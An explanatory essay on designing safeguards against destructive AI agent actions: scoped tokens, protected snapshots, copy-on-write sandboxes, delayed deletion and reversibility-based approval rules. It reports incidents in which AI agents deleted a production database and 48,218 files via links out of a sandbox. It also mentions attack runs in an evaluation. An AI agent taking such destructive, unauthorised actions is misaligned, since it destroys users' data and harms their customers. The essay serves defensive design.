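This agent had no reason to touch live data, so least authority would have prevented the loss. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says it did, but that customers could easily end up with the broadest kind. Most of the narrower tokens he lists are limited in where they work, not in what they can do there, so a token for the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live data.

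The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Will Madden, who works for a company that makes database tools, argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than agents (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). He has a commercial interest in this view, and the agents did make bad decisions. But he is right to put the safeguard in the tools, because denying an agent permission to delete live data prevents mistakes that a better model would only make less often.

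### Snapshots the program can't delete

A snapshot is a saved copy of data as it was at one moment. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on the design of AI agents, proposes that the system take one automatically before every destructive action.

Crane's backups and Grigorev's visible snapshots disappeared with the original data, so a program that can change data shouldn't be able to delete its snapshots. The system also has to keep snapshots long enough for someone to notice a mistake, unlike KeyKOS's saves, which last only minutes.

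Grigorev now stores some backups outside Terraform's control. Every night an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to test that the backup works. He also turned on versioning for the backup files, so the earlier version remains when somebody changes or deletes one.

Restoring a snapshot can destroy work too. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with four text files that an agent edited and someone else then edited. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit if the two changes were in separate paragraphs. If both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Like restoring a whole file, Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen point, including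 the user's own changes.

### Working on a copy and reviewing the result

A program can also work on a copy from the start, so that the originals don't change until somebody accepts the result. Copying a large folder for every job would be slow, but Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe a file system called BranchFS that avoids most of the copying:

1. The program sees what looks like the ordinary folder. BranchFS hasn't copied anything yet.
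2. When the program first changes a file, BranchFS copies that file and changes the copy. When the program deletes a file, BranchFS only marks it as deleted.
3. At the end, the user or her software either applies all the changes to the real folder or discards them.

Creating a working copy took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and applying a megabyte of changes took about 2 milliseconds. A user would not notice either delay. Wang and Zheng add that Claude Code saves earlier versions of individual files but misses changes made by typed commands, the usual way a generated script changes files.

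A user who asks for a thousand photos to be renamed won't check every name before accepting the changes. A summary such as "1,000 renamed, 12 deleted" would still let her see that something had gone wrong.

However, a link inside a BranchFS copy can point to a fixed location outside it, and a program that follows the link reaches the original files. A developer reported a similar accident in September 2026, when Claude Code followed links into live files while rebuilding a test environment. It deleted 48,218 of them in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The only source is a Reddit post that the developer later deleted, so the details are uncertain. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the accident also damaged the project's saved file history. A sandbox that makes the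 original files read-only would stop programs from changing them through such links.

### Delayed deletion

Railway already had a safeguard that could have protected PocketOS. When a customer deleted a volume on its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the customer had time to cancel. But when a program sent the same request directly, Railway erased the volume at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a Railway employee explains that another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request.

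On a home computer, 48 hours may be too short. If the receipt program deletes a folder on Friday evening and the user next looks on Monday, the folder is gone. A month would be safer, but deleted files would take up space for longer, and private files the user wanted to get rid of would stay on the computer. The program should have permission to move files to the trash but not to empty it. Delayed deletion also needs versioning, because a program can destroy a document without deleting it by overwriting it with an empty one.

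### What nobody can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a mathematical definition of a reversible action. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action, *a*⁻¹, that cancels it:

*a*⁻¹ ∘ *a* = no change

Waghmare and Sufi set three practical conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have saved that state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the right to restore it. And no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

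A sent email fails the last condition because the sender may be able to delete it but can't make the recipient forget it. A leaked password fails too. Changing it keeps a thief out from then on, but the thief still has whatever they already read. A payment is sometimes less final because the recipient may refund it, but the payer can't count on that.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The examples below apply them to programs on a home computer.

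| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read a photo | Go ahead |
| Restorable | Rename a photo, with the old name saved | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Book a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget she has set |
| Hard to recover | Change who can open a shared folder | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Email a document to somebody | Never without a person's authorisation |

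*POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action in advance for each step of a job and, if the job fails, carries out those actions in reverse order. It could cancel a hotel booking and then a flight, but it couldn't recall a document that had already been sent.

A system can also delay an irreversible action so that someone has time to cancel it. Wang and Zheng suggest holding a program's outgoing messages until someone accepts its changes to files. The system could likewise hold the receipt program's PDF in an outbox for a few hours on Friday.

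### When to ask a person

Whether an action can be undone is a better basis for asking the user to approve it than how many files it changes. A rule based on the number of files would interrupt her for a thousand renamed photos, which the system can easily restore, but would let through a single email with her passport attached. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also did so with a single request.

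A system should also ask for confirmation before a recoverable action if losing the data for a few days would do serious harm. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

Sorting actions correctly is hard because the same action can be reversible in one place and not in another. When Waghmare and Sufi typed text into simple web forms, closed the tab and reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When Sufi, with AI help, reviewed their draft classes for 148 tools, he agreed with 75 and thought 67 should be stricter.

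Their main test used 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on simulated tasks. In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. Their rules would have required asking a person before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that requires asking before every change. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

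The rules didn't reduce interruptions, though. On 1,209 ordinary runs, they would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Saving a file's earlier state before changing it removed only one of those requests, possibly because many of the tasks involve bookings, payments or messages. Programs that mostly edit files should need fewer requests if the system keeps old versions, but Waghmare and Sufi didn't test this.

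The receipt program's only irreversible action is sending the PDF. The user can authorise it in advance because she can state its limits: one file a week, to one accountant. She then doesn't have to approve it every Friday, but the system should require her approval again if the recipient changes.
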